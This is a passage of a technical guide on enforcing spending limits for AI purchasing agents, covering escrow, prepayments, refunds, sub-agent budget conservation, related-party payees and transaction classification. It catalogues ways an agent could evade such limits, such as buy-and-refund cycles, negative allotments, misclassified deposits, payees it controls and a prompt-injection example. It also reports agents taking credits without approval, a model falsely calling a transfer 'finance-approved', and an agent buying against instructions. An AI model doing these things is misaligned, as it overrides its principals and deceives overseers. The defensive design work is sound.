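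The team could also lose more than the escrow balance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a cap on the total penalties that an agent could owe under all its open contracts. One way it suggests to enforce the cap is to hold the agent's payment in escrow, so that an agent that breaks a contract loses the payment and also owes a penalty. Baxi leaves the details of the escrow to future work and has not tested the scheme, but a team can easily add up possible penalties in the same way. If the team could lose $3,000 in escrow and also owe a $500 penalty, the agent should reserve $3,500.

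The monthly count does not change when the escrow agent pays the seller, because it already includes the money. The amount outstanding may change if the seller delivers in stages. Suppose the custom equipment comes in two parts, for $1,800 and $1,200. Once the team has accepted the first part and the escrow agent has released $1,800, only $1,200 is outstanding. If the escrow agent releases the $1,800 before delivery, the full $3,000 is still outstanding, because the team has not received anything yet.

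A dispute should not change the count. The $3,000 continues to count until the money has returned or the team has accepted the goods. This applies even if the team is confident of winning or the escrow agent has ruled in its favour, because the seller may be able to appeal. The ledger should add any fee for the dispute as a new cost.

These rules assume that the escrow agent is independent. If the seller owns the escrow company, or the same people run both, the conditions for release offer little protection. The team should then treat funding the escrow as a direct payment to the seller and apply any limit on payments to that seller. It also shouldn't accept the escrow company's word that the conditions have been met or that a refund is coming. The team has to check ownership before funding the escrow. It has to use a company register or a list it maintains, because a purchasing agent may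 repeat what the seller told it.

Escrow terms may let the buyer change the recipient later. An agent could then fund an escrow for approved equipment and redirect the money to another seller for something else. The monthly total would still be correct, but nobody would have approved the second purchase. A change of recipient should therefore go through the same checks as a new payment, without adding the amount to the monthly total again.

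If a payment counts against the limit when the agent funds the escrow, escrow uses as much of the limit as paying the seller in advance. An agent therefore can't gain room under the limit by choosing escrow, but the rule also doesn't reward it for choosing the safer method. An order that takes three months to build will use up $3,000 of the limit on outstanding money the whole time. A team that wants to encourage escrow can set a higher limit on outstanding money for a few escrow companies it has checked.

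### Prepayments, vendor credits and gift cards

FASAB lists advances and prepayments among a federal agency's assets. A prepayment is an asset because the supplier owes the buyer goods or services, and spreading the cost over the period of use fairly shows what each month's work cost. But the supplier has all the money from the first day, and federal budget records take account of this. According to the Department of Defense's *Receipt and Distribution of Budgetary Resources* (2025), the department's obligations include orders that it has prepaid but not yet received. An undelivered order can therefore use up the budget even though the financial accounts record it as an asset.

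A spending limit should likewise count a prepayment in full when the agent pays. Using the balance later adds nothing to the monthly count, but the ledger must show how much is left. In the example below, the agent buys $3,000 of cloud credit in June and uses it over the following weeks.

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for credit | $3,000 | $0 |
| Credit used | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Added to the monthly count | $3,000 | $0 |
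| Outstanding at the end of the month | $2,000 | $500 |

If the ledger counted both the payment and the use of the credit, it would show $5,500 by the end of July, although only $3,000 had left the team's account. The simplest way to avoid this is to record the credit as a separate means of payment, like a second card, so that the software can identify purchases made with money it has already counted.

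The agent still needs permission for each purchase it makes with the credit. If the team requires approval for payments above $2,500, it should also require approval for spending $2,600 of credit. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a general top-up and then buy something that nobody would have approved. The supplier should send the balance directly to the ledger, and the team should compare it with the expected balance. A difference could mean that someone has used the credit outside the team's software.

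Credit from earlier months also lets the agent consume more in a month than the monthly limit. With limits of $10,000 on monthly payments and $5,000 on outstanding money, the agent could start July with $5,000 of credit, use all of it, and make $10,000 of new payments, consuming up to $15,000 of goods and services at the prices the team paid. This is acceptable if the monthly limit is meant only to protect the team's cash. If it is also meant to restrict how much the agent can do before someone reviews its work, the team should cap the use of credit as well.

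Suppliers sometimes sell $3,300 of credit for $3,000, or give new customers credit for free. The limit should count only what the team paid, but the ledger should record all the credit, since the agent can buy things with it. Each automatic top-up is a new payment and should be checked against the limit like any other. If the software cannot stop the supplier from taking the money, the team should turn off automatic top-ups or reserve the most they could cost in a month.

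Gift cards are riskier than credit in a named account because anyone with the code can usually spend the balance. The team has no account to freeze and may have no statement that lists what the card paid for. The team should treat the money as spent on the day of purchase and record the card's balance. Keeping the code in the payment software is also safer, because the agent can then request a purchase but cannot pass the code to anyone else. If the agent uses one stored balance to buy another, such as a gift card bought with store credit, the ledger should move the amount to the new balance instead of recording it as used. Most purchasing agents have little need for gift cards, and a team can forbid them.

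The main drawback of counting prepayments in full is that it discourages taking annual discounts. Suppose the $6,000 data subscription would cost $600 a month if paid monthly. Paying for the year saves $1,200 but uses 60% of one month's limit. The team could approve a one-off exception or let the agent borrow from later months. Borrowing would raise the June limit by $5,500, to $15,500, and lower the limit for each of the next eleven months by $500. The agent would then have $9,500 for other purchases each month, and the total limit for the year would stay at $120,000. The subscription would also need an exception from a $5,000 limit on outstanding money.

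### Refunds and chargebacks

A refund can count in financial accounts before it arrives. FASAB tells federal agencies to record a receivable, an amount owed to them, once they establish a claim to the money. This is correct for a report on what an agency owns, but if a spending limit restores headroom at that point, the AI agent can spend money that the seller still has.

A gross monthly limit avoids the problem, but some teams will find it too strict when goods turn out to be faulty. They can let a refund restore room under the limit on three conditions. The refund restores no more than the amount first counted in the ledger for the purchase, it does so only once the cash is back in the account that paid, and it applies only to the limit for the month of the purchase.

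For a purchase i, let cᵢ be the amount first counted and bᵢ the cash that has come back so far. The purchase then contributes

cᵢ − min(bᵢ, cᵢ)

to the count for its own month. This is never negative, so refunds can't raise the headroom above the original limit.

US federal law has similar conditions. Agencies must normally hand any money they receive to the Treasury, so that they can't add to the budget Congress gave them. Refunds are an exception, and GAO defines them to include returned advances, overpayments and mistaken payments. In a 1995 case, the Central Intelligence Agency had paid a former employee under a fraudulent contract, and GAO allowed it to put any money it recovered back into the budget the payments came from.

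GAO's *Disposition of Interest Earned on State Tax Refund Obtained by Contractor* (2004) limits how much a refund can restore. The Department of Energy had reimbursed a contractor for state taxes that turned out to be too high, and the state later returned $11.27 million in overpaid tax plus $2.49 million in interest. GAO let the department put the tax back into its budget, but not the interest. The department argued that the interest only preserved the value of the money. GAO replied that Congress provides specific amounts, and that the money would have earned no interest if it had stayed in the budget. Under the same rule, a $1,540 refund on an agent's $1,500 purchase restores $1,500 to its spending limit, whether the extra $40 is interest, a goodwill payment or a change in the exchange rate.

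Compensation is not a refund either. *Applicability of the Miscellaneous Receipts Act to an Arbitral Award* (2018), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concerns a US aid agency that won a case against a contractor and received $97,575 for its legal costs. The agency wanted to keep the money because it would make the agency whole. The office disagreed because the agency had received the legal services it paid for and had not overpaid. But the opinion cites earlier guidance that treats returned goods and price reductions on unsatisfactory purchases as refunds. By this test, $200 off a damaged monitor would restore headroom, but $200 in damages for a late delivery would not.

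Similarly, the Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Executive Refunds (ER) Policy* forbids state agencies to use refund entries for damages, settlements or judgments, and puts refunds above $5,000 in pending status. An agent's ledger could also hold large refunds for review. It should require every refund to name the original purchase and come from the original seller or its payment processor. Otherwise, someone could restore room under the spending limit by entering a loan or a customer's payment as a refund.

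#### When the cash must arrive, and which month it belongs to

Federal rules distinguish between cancelling an unpaid order and getting money back. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *SF 133, Report on Budget Execution and Budgetary Resources* (2025), an agency records a reduction in an unpaid obligation as an adjustment, but it records a refund only when it receives the money. The Office also tells agencies, in its *GTAS Edits 216 and 233 Update* (2026), not to pay bills out of money that others still owe them unless a law specifically allows it. An agent that cancels an unpaid order can therefore get its reserved amount back once the seller confirms the cancellation, but an agent that has already paid has to wait until it receives the refund.

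Software documentation can blur this distinction, because "refund" may also mean returning a reserved amount to the budget. In Avery SDK's sample code, the application returns the amount when a paid call fails. This is correct if no payment went out, which the developer should confirm before releasing the amount.

The third condition concerns the period. GAO explains that if an agency's budget was for a single year, the refund goes back to that year even if it has ended. After the year ends, the agency can use the money only to correct that year's obligations, not to take on new ones. The account for a one-year budget normally closes five years later, and any refunds after that go to the Treasury.

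As an exception, the Department of Defense may credit refunds on government purchase and travel cards to certain accounts that are current when the refund arrives, which presumably saves the work of tracing many small refunds. An agent's software can usually trace refunds automatically, so it has less need for such an exception. If a refund is too small to be worth tracing, it is safer to restore nothing to the agent's spending limit. GAO similarly lets agencies send the money to the Treasury instead of crediting the old budget.

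Designers of agent payments don't seem to have settled on a rule for refunds. sysdesign-wiki's *Agent payment budget cap*, an unofficial description of a service that Cloudflare and Stripe launched in April 2026, reports a default limit of $100 a month for each provider. It lists as an open question whether refunds and chargebacks restore room under the limit in the same period or the next. The month of the purchase is the better choice, because only that month's total included the purchase.

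#### A late refund

Suppose the agent bought a $1,500 instrument in May, and the ledger counted $9,800 for the month, including the instrument. The team sends the instrument back at the end of May, and the refund arrives in late June. While the seller has both the instrument and the money, the $1,500 is outstanding. When the refund arrives, the amount outstanding falls by $1,500 and the May count falls to $8,300. The June limit stays at $10,000.

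Correcting May's total for the refund can still be useful. If a hotel adds a late charge of $250 for a May stay, the total is $8,550 with the refund and $10,050 without it. This resembles the federal rule that refunds to an old budget can pay for corrections to old obligations.

When a limit covers the previous 30 days, a refund should reduce the original purchase entry and leave its date unchanged. A purchase on 20 May stops counting on 19 June. A refund on 10 June therefore frees the refunded amount nine days early, while a refund on 25 June frees nothing because the purchase no longer counts.

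#### A refund as store credit

If the seller gives the team $1,500 of store credit instead, the monthly count stays the same because no cash has returned. The ledger records the $1,500 as an outstanding balance with the seller until the agent uses it. The agent can spend the credit without adding to the count, subject to the usual approvals.

If the ledger restored headroom for the credit, the agent would return a $1,500 instrument and have $1,500 of credit plus another $1,500 of headroom, enough for $3,000 of purchases. A seller may also refund cash for a purchase the agent made with credit. That refund belongs to the month the team bought the credit, because the ledger counted the money then.

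#### Repeated buying and refunding

Suppose the agent buys goods for $2,000, returns them, and gets back $1,900 after a $100 restocking fee. It waits for each refund before it buys again, and every refund arrives within the month. The table compares three versions of a $10,000 monthly limit.

| Rule | Purchases allowed | Total paid out | Fees if the agent returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross: refunds restore nothing | 5 | $10,000 | $500 |
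| Net: refunds restore headroom | 81 | $162,000 | $8,100 |
| Net, but refunds restore at most $2,000 a month | 6 | $12,000 | $600 |

Under the net rule, each completed cycle uses only $100 of the limit. After 80 cycles, the agent has $2,000 left and can buy once more. Every cycle meets all three conditions for refunds, so those conditions are not enough to stop this. A limit on outstanding money wouldn't stop it either, because the seller never owes more than $2,000 in goods or refunds. Federal refund rules also don't prevent such cycles within a single year, although an agency is unlikely to buy and return goods as fast as software can.

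The third rule does prevent them. If L is the monthly limit and R is the most that refunds can restore in a month, total payments can't exceed L + R. The rule lets the agent replace an occasional faulty item but raises the maximum slightly.

The table also shows why the net rule must restore headroom only after the refunded cash arrives. If it restored headroom when the seller promised a refund, the agent could make all 81 purchases before any money came back. A seller that broke its promises could then keep $162,000, even though the agent's limit was $10,000.

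#### Chargebacks

A chargeback is a refund that the card issuer takes from the seller after the buyer disputes a charge. The issuer may provisionally credit the buyer's account while it investigates, and take the money back if the seller wins. The credit should therefore restore headroom only after the issuer's decision is final. If the issuer later reverses a credit that the ledger has already accepted, the purchase should count again in its original month.

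Sometimes the seller pays a refund while the chargeback is still in progress, and the team receives $3,000 for a $1,500 purchase. The formula restores only $1,500. The team may have to return the rest, so the ledger should record it as money owed. A person should approve each dispute before the agent files it, since a false claim would harm the seller and could bring the team money it has no right to.

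These rules will sometimes delay honest work. An agent that needs to replace a faulty $1,500 instrument may have to wait several weeks for the refund before the replacement fits within its limit. The agent can ask the seller for an exchange, which moves no money and so uses none of the limit. If the seller refuses, the team can approve an extra $1,500 for the replacement and not add the refund back to the agent's available budget when it arrives.

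## Writing the rules for internal transfers and sub-agents

Unlike deposits, escrow and prepayments, an internal transfer only moves money between the team's own accounts, so most ledgers give it weight zero. Groups of companies do much the same in their consolidated accounts, which treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as what the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* calls a "single economic entity".

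### Why consolidated accounts cancel transfers

Suppose a company sells goods to its subsidiary for $100, and the subsidiary sells them to a customer for $120. The two companies' separate accounts show total sales of $220, but the group has received only $120 from outsiders. The IFRS Foundation therefore requires the group to eliminate the internal sale in full, along with any internal debts and cash flows.

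The same reasoning applies to an agent. If it moves $2,500 to a project account and then spends $2,000 of that on equipment, counting both transactions gives $4,500, although only $2,000 has left the team. Counting only the purchase gives the right answer if purchases from the project account count toward the same limit, but if they don't, the count stays at zero.

For a spending limit, an account should belong to the group only if its payments count toward the same total. This test is narrower than the one accountants use, which groups companies based on who controls them, so the team may well own accounts that fail it.

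The accounting standard also requires every company in the group to follow the same policies, or the group has to adjust its figures. An agent's accounts need consistent policies too. If the main ledger gives deposits a weight of 1 but the project account's ledger still gives them zero, the agent can transfer money without using any of the limit and pay its deposits from the project account. When a subsidiary can't practicably report on the same date as its parent, the standard allows a gap of up to three months. An agent could use up the limit many times over in that period, so its accounts have to share one count that the software updates before each payment.

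### Transfers out of the limit

Cancelling a transfer fails when the receiving account has no limit, because the agent can then move and spend any amount. It can also fail when the receiving account has its own limit. An agent with a $10,000 limit that moves $5,000 to a project account with a separate $5,000 limit can spend $15,000 in total. The team may have intended this. But if the agent can open new accounts that each start with a default limit of $5,000, opening five would add $25,000, which the team probably did not intend.

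A transfer counts in full when the money leaves, unless the software has confirmed that the receiving account's payments enter the same count. A new or unknown account is therefore outside the group until someone connects it to the ledger. Unspent money that comes back can restore headroom on the same conditions as a refund.

### Transfers into the limit

An agent can also receive money from another budget. Suppose it has $1,000 of headroom and receives $2,000 from the marketing team. If the software calculates headroom from the account balance, or records the transfer as a negative amount, the agent can now spend $3,000. The company is no poorer, so its consolidated accounts show nothing unusual, but the marketing team has lost $2,000 that it may have needed. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took cloud credits from teams without finance approval, and those teams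 could have needed the credits too.

An incoming transfer should therefore leave the limit unchanged. The limit should rise only if the owner of the budget losing the money has approved the change, and the software should lower that budget's limit by the same amount in the same step. If the research team has a limit of $10,000 and the marketing team has one of $8,000, moving $2,000 from marketing to research changes the limits to $12,000 and $6,000, and the total stays at $18,000.

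The marketing team can transfer only money that it hasn't spent or committed. If it has already used $7,000 of its $8,000, it can transfer $1,000. The approval has to come before the money moves, because an agent may spend the money long before anyone reviews the transfer. The receiving agent and its sub-agents can't give that approval. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, has a similar rule for authority in general. It requires a new grant from an independent authority when an agent needs more than its parent can delegate.

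### The conservation rule

An agent that hands work to sub-agents usually hands over part of its budget as well. Let B be the agent's budget, s its own spending including open commitments, and b₁ to bₙ the amounts it has allotted to sub-agents. The conservation rule is

s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

An allotment works like a reservation in the parent's ledger. If sub-agent i has spent or committed cᵢ by the time it finishes, the parent gets back bᵢ − cᵢ, and cᵢ stays in the count.

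Suppose a parent agent has $10,000. It allots $3,000 to sub-agent A for conference travel and $4,000 to sub-agent B for cloud computing.

| Step | Parent can spend | A can spend | B can spend | Spent so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Parent makes the allotments | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Parent spends $2,500, A $2,200 and B $4,000 | $500 | $800 | $0 | $8,700 | $10,000 |
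| A finishes and returns $800 | $1,300 | $0 | $0 | $8,700 | $10,000 |

The total is the same in every row because each dollar is either spent or available to exactly one agent. Suppose instead that the software copies the allowances to the sub-agents without subtracting them from the parent's budget. The parent still appears to have $10,000 and spends $9,500 of it.

| Step | Parent can spend | A can spend | B can spend | Spent so far | Total |
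|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Software copies the allowances | $10,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $17,000 |
| Parent spends $9,500, A $2,200 and B $4,000 | $500 | $800 | $0 | $15,700 | $17,000 |
| A finishes and returns $800 | $1,300 | $0 | $0 | $15,700 | $17,000 |

No agent has exceeded the figure in its own ledger, but together they have spent $15,700. The last step also gives the parent $800 that it never gave up. If each sub-agent instead receives a copy of the whole budget, the three agents can spend $30,000 in total. If A and B each pass full copies to two sub-agents of their own, seven agents can spend $70,000.

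When the software moves the money properly, the limit holds however many levels of sub-agents there are. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by working from the bottom up. An agent without sub-agents can't spend more than its budget. If each of a parent's sub-agents, together with all the agents below it, also stays within its budget, their combined spending is at most the sum of those budgets, b₁ + … + bₙ. Adding the parent's own spending gives a total of at most B, the parent's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the top.

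The proof works only if the formula includes s, the parent's own spending. A rule that just compares the sub-agents' budgets with the parent's would let a parent with $10,000 allot all of it and then spend another $3,000 itself. The proof also covers retries and changes of plan, because these draw on the same budget as the first attempt.

When sub-agents share a parent's budget, the software has to keep one running total of their spending as well as a ceiling for each. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design for passing authority between agents in which budget ceilings can only decrease along the chain. Two sub-agents with ceilings of $9,000 each would satisfy that condition under a parent with $10,000, but could spend $18,000 between them. Zhu and Wang point out that AIP, an identity protocol for agents, includes a dollar ceiling of this kind but leaves the running total to whatever software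 runs the agents.

As with reservations, the software must check the parent's remaining budget and subtract each allotment in one step. Otherwise, a parent with $5,000 left could give $3,000 to each of two sub-agents that it creates at the same moment.

### What may come back, and when

In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, a parent lends each child part of its own budget. The system refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget, and when a child retires, its loan goes back to the parent. Retiring an agent also retires every agent below it. Teams should copy this rule, because otherwise a retired sub-agent's own sub-agents could keep spending money that the parent has taken back. If the budget is real money, the ledger must also subtract what the child has spent from the amount it returns to the parent.

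Cancelling a sub-agent's work doesn't prove it has stopped. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* notes that a cancellation may take time to reach a disconnected task, and recommends short-lived permissions for high-risk actions. An expiry date on an allotment prevents new payments after that date, but a payment the sub-agent has already sent may still go through. The parent should get back only the amount the ledger shows is unspent.

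Zhu and Wang give a fuller version of the equation for this purpose. In slightly simpler terms, it is

issued = available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off

Money is in transit when it has left one agent's ledger but the other agent's ledger has not yet accepted it. Neither agent can spend it in the meantime. The transfer ends with an acceptance or a cancellation, never both, and a missing reply counts as neither. An amount is uncertain when nobody knows the outcome of the payment it belongs to, and even writing it off doesn't make it available again.

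Two branches of work may also use the same agent. Suppose A and B both ask one specialist agent to check an equipment list and point it to the same $1,000 allotment. Software that adds the two references would give the specialist $2,000. To prevent this, the ledger should combine allotments only if they consist of different money, and should close the original allotments as it opens the combined one.

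When money is divided in advance, A may need $500 that sits unused in B's allotment. A common pool of $1,000 avoids this problem while both agents can reach the ledger, but Zhu and Wang prove that it can't work safely when they are cut off from each other. If only A receives a request to spend the $1,000, A has to approve it for the pool to be useful, and the same goes for B. If both receive such a request, neither knows about the other's, so both approve and they spend $2,000. During an outage, an agent should therefore be able to spend only what it already holds.

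Zhu and Wang also prove that a system built on their rules keeps total spending within the budget. This proof relies on several assumptions, including that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. They tested a small prototype with simulated crashes and lost messages. The results are good evidence for the logic but little evidence of how often a live payment system would leave money stranded.

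### The rule in practice: Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) adds a conservation rule to a contract that sets an agent's budget, deadline, permitted tools and criteria for success. For each resource, such as tokens, calls to outside services or dollars, the agents' total use can't exceed the system's budget. An agent that delegates work issues subcontracts, whose budgets must fit within its own.

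The contracts usually keep 10% to 15% of the budget in reserve and divide the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each job, or by request. When an agent finishes, its unused budget goes into a common pool:

pool = reserve + the sum of (bᵢ − cᵢ) for the agents that have finished

With $10,000, a 10% reserve and two agents, each agent would start with $4,500. If one finished after spending $3,000, the pool would hold $2,500.

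Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics. One agent gathered material, another analysed it and a third wrote the report. They shared 100,000 tokens and had limits on particular tools, such as six web searches for the agent gathering material. Ye and Tan report zero conservation violations, meaning only that the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, which the software checked as it handed them out. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40% too many, before the software stopped it. This was not a conservation violation, because the budgets themselves were still within the total.

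In the pool formula, that agent contributes −16,000, which correctly reduces what the others can use. Programmers often replace a negative balance with zero, but doing so here would leave the overspending out of the count.

Ye and Tan explain that the software can't tell how many tokens a call uses until the call ends. A contract can therefore block the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. A purchasing agent's spending is easier to limit, because the seller usually states a price and the card issuer can decline anything above it. The experiment used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, which are old by now, but their age matters little for a test of whether software divides a budget correctly.

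Their largest reported saving comes from another experiment, in which a pair of agents wrote and checked code for 70 problems. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens without contracts to 3,461 with them. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The contracts combined a token limit with fewer permitted rounds and prompts about the remaining budget, so the saving can't be credited to any one of these. The saving also isn't evidence about conservation between agents.

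A team should check whether its own software divides budgets. Ye and Tan looked at eight common frameworks for building agents and found limits on steps, time or tokens, but no conservation rule for delegation. They relied mostly on documentation from 2025, so some frameworks may have added one since.

### A budget that the program cannot copy

Khan's Token Budgets library instead makes it impossible for a program to copy a budget by mistake. The library is written in Rust, a programming language that can limit a value to one holder at a time. Splitting a budget replaces it with two smaller ones that add up to the same amount, and merging does the reverse. If a programmer tries to give the same budget to two sub-agents, or to use a parent's budget after splitting it, the program won't build. If a sub-agent crashes and loses its budget, the agents can spend less than the limit but never more.

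The test with three sub-agents described earlier also compared this approach with an ordinary shared counter. Each call in that test cost 23 units and needed a reservation of 31.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed per trial | Spent per trial | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
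| Split budgets that cannot be copied | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budgets that cannot be copied | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter in Rust with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The request in the last row was shorter, which explains the lower spending. So a properly locked counter prevented overspending just as reliably as the special budget type. The budget type's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock, and Khan's catalogue of overruns suggests that people do make this kind of mistake.

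Splitting also wasted more of the budget. With a budget of 60 units, each sub-agent received 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could do anything. The locked counter let one sub-agent work. A team with a small budget may therefore prefer a shared counter, if all the sub-agents can reach it.

Khan repeated the test of the unlocked counter with budgets of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units. Spending exceeded the budget only when the budget was below 69 units, the cost of three calls. A team that tests its software with a generous budget would therefore miss the fault, and might discover it only when money ran short.

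The library protects budgets only within a single program. If sub-agents run on separate machines, they need a shared ledger or a protocol such as Zhu and Wang's. Most teams also can't use the library directly, because it is written in Rust and none of the frameworks in Khan's catalogue is. For them, the practical lesson is to lock the counter and make it the only way to get permission for a payment.

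### Negative and unlimited allotments

*Concordat*, an agent library, also moves a sub-agent's allowance out of the parent's budget. It once accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10,000 could allot −$2,000 to a sub-agent and raise its own budget to $12,000. The two budgets still added up to $10,000, so a check on the total alone would have passed. Even after the parent had spent all $12,000, s + b₁ ≤ B would have held, because $12,000 − $2,000 = $10,000.

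The conservation rule must therefore also require every allotment, spending entry and return to be zero or more. Since version 0.0.4, *Concordat* has required all amounts to be finite as well as non-negative. Khan's library stores budgets as a type of number that can't be negative, so it doesn't need a separate check.

The same update to *Concordat* fixed an error that kept agents running after their dollar budget had reached zero, so even a correctly divided budget would not have stopped them. The library also requires a sub-agent to have a limit on every resource that its parent has a limit on. Suppose a parent with $10,000 and 50 purchases left creates a sub-agent with $1,000 and no stated number of purchases. If the software treats the blank field as "no limit", the sub-agent could make more than 50 purchases. Software should treat a blank field as zero instead.

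### Payees that the agent or its operator controls

An outside payee isn't always independent of the agent or its operator. The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, may be different from the principal. Suppose the research team hires a purchasing agent from a software firm, and the agent pays $2,000 a month for data cleaning to another business the firm owns. Or suppose the agent itself holds the password to a seller's account. In both cases, the ledger records a purchase with weight 1, and spending stays within the monthly limit.

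But the money may still be available to the agent. After five months, the payee would have $10,000. In the sixth month, the agent could spend all of it on top of that month's limit, on things that no ledger records and nobody approved. A payee under the agent's control could also confirm a delivery that never happened, so that the payment would no longer count toward the limit on outstanding money. Or it could send a refund whenever the agent needed more room under a limit.

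Accountants call parties with this kind of connection "related parties." Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures*, a company's related parties include other members of its group, the people who control or manage it, their close family, and businesses that those people control. Related parties may agree to deals that strangers would refuse, or set different prices than strangers would. Under the standard, accountants should look at the substance of a relationship and not merely its legal form.

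The rules on consolidated accounts go further and require a company to consider whether another party is its "de facto agent", meaning that the company can direct the party to act on its behalf, even without a contract. The IFRS Foundation's examples of possible de facto agents include a party that received its stake in a business as a loan from the company and one that can't finance its operations without the company's support. Comparable signs that a seller is acting for a purchasing agent would be that the agent opened the seller's account, can log in to it, or supplied the money the seller runs on.

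Under the related-party standard, a company isn't related to a supplier just because it depends on that supplier, or to another company just because they share a director. The team's main cloud provider is therefore not a related party just because it receives most of the budget. Using the same AI model as the buyer wouldn't by itself make a seller a related party either, though the team may still want to check the prices the two agree on.

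For companies, the main remedy is disclosure. They must report the amounts and terms, outstanding balances and commitments, guarantees, and debts the other party may not pay. A parent and its subsidiaries must disclose their relationship even if they have had no transactions. A team can likewise ask the operator to list its related businesses before the agent starts work, and add every account the agent can access to that list.

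Disclosing a payment to a related payee afterwards is too late to protect a spending limit, so a person should approve each one in advance and compare the price with an independent quote. The full payment should count against the limit, and a refund from that payee shouldn't free up room under the limit without review. The payment should remain outstanding until someone other than the payee or the agent confirms the delivery.

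A payment to a payee that the agent or its operator controls should count as spending, because the money has left the principal's control. Consolidated accounts cancel transfers between companies that the same parent controls, but that logic does not apply here because the principal does not control the payee.

### What the conservation rule cannot detect

The conservation rule compares amounts in a ledger with one another. As Zhu and Wang point out, a conserved ledger doesn't prove that a supplier reported the true cost, or that the agent had no other way to pay. If a supplier charges $900 and reports $600, the books balance at $600. If two sub-agents order the same equipment under different descriptions, each order fits its budget, but the team pays twice.

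The rule also takes the weight of each transaction class as given. If a sub-agent records a $3,000 purchase as a deposit, which has weight zero, the purchase uses none of its allotment, and the sum over all the agents is still correct. The arithmetic also cannot show who owns a payee or whether the goods were worth the price.

Payments that bypass the ledger are the most serious gap because they have no upper bound. If a sub-agent can use a company card that nobody connected to the software, its purchases don't change any balance in the ledger. The card issuer's statement will list them, but the team has to know about the card to check the statement.

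## Deciding who classifies a transaction and where the check sits

If every outgoing payment counts in full toward the spending limit, a transaction's class matters less, but it still matters for internal transfers, refunds and any separate allowance for deposits. If the deposit allowance is $4,000 a month, an agent that has used up its $10,000 limit can buy another $4,000 of goods by recording the purchases as deposits.

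### What each source knows

A ledger can take the class from the agent, from the seller's category code, from the payment system or from a human reviewer.

| Source of the class | What it reveals | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | The purpose of the payment and the task it belongs to | The agent, and anyone who can manipulate it |
| The seller's category code | The seller's line of business | The seller, and the agent when it chooses a seller |
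| The payment system's record | The amount, the date and the accounts | The seller, and the agent when it chooses how to pay |
| A human reviewer | The terms of the contract and the purpose, if the reviewer looks for them | Whoever prepares the information |

The agent usually knows most about a purchase, but the limit exists to restrain the agent, and others can manipulate what it writes. For example, a seller's web page could contain hidden instructions that tell the agent to record the payment as a refundable deposit. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's open standard for purchases by agents, assumes that developers cannot prevent this kind of attack, called prompt injection. The standard therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code, not a language model, to carry out the checks. An agent's description is worth keeping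 as a record of purpose, but it should never reduce the amount counted against the limit.

Category codes are harder for an agent to influence. Ramp's *Agent cards* lists restricted codes for securities brokers, betting and "quasi cash", meaning things that are easy to turn into money. Codes work well when everything a seller offers belongs in the same class, but a cloud provider has the same code whether it sells $3,000 of computing or $3,000 of credit. The code also depends on how the seller registered. Revolut's *Setting a monthly spending limit* describes weekly limits on card payments that vary with the seller's registered business type, so two shops that sell the same equipment could fall under different limits.

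The payment system has the best evidence of how much money moved, when, and to which account, but it can't distinguish a refundable deposit from a purchase, because both are payments to the seller. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. A team can make that connection for its own agent by numbering each request and attaching the number to the payment and the invoice.

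AP2 deliberately separates this information to protect privacy. The seller receives the list of items. The card network and the company that supplies the payment details receive the seller's name, the amount and a code that identifies the order without revealing what is in it. These two also check the budget, but they can't see whether $3,000 paid for equipment or for store credit, so a budget that relies on them has to count either one in full.

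A human reviewer can read the contract and find out whether a deposit is refundable. But if the agent writes the summary, the reviewer may only be approving the agent's description, which may be false. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, claimed that an unapproved transfer was "finance-approved". Reviewers also can't check hundreds of payments an hour. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirmation call for outgoing payments, a practice that suits large invoices better than small automated purchases.

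Most teams can have software classify each transaction using the payment record, the invoice, and a register of sellers and accounts that the agent can't edit. People then need to review only the payments that don't match the register.

### Unknown classes and later changes

Some payments won't fit any class, because the seller is new, the invoice is missing or nobody anticipated that kind of payment. An outgoing payment of unknown class should count in full, and incoming money of unknown class should not restore any headroom. If a $2,000 payment counts in full and turns out to be an internal transfer, the team loses $2,000 of headroom until someone corrects the entry. If the payment counts as zero and turns out to be a purchase, the agent can spend the $2,000 again, and can repeat this with every similar payment.

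AP2 has a stricter default for a related problem. Software that checks a user's permission must treat any condition it does not recognise as failed. By contrast, counting an unknown payment in full still lets the agent make the payment if it fits within the remaining limit.

Sources may also disagree, as when the agent enters a deposit but the invoice lists equipment. The ledger can then use the highest weight that any source supports:

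w = max(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

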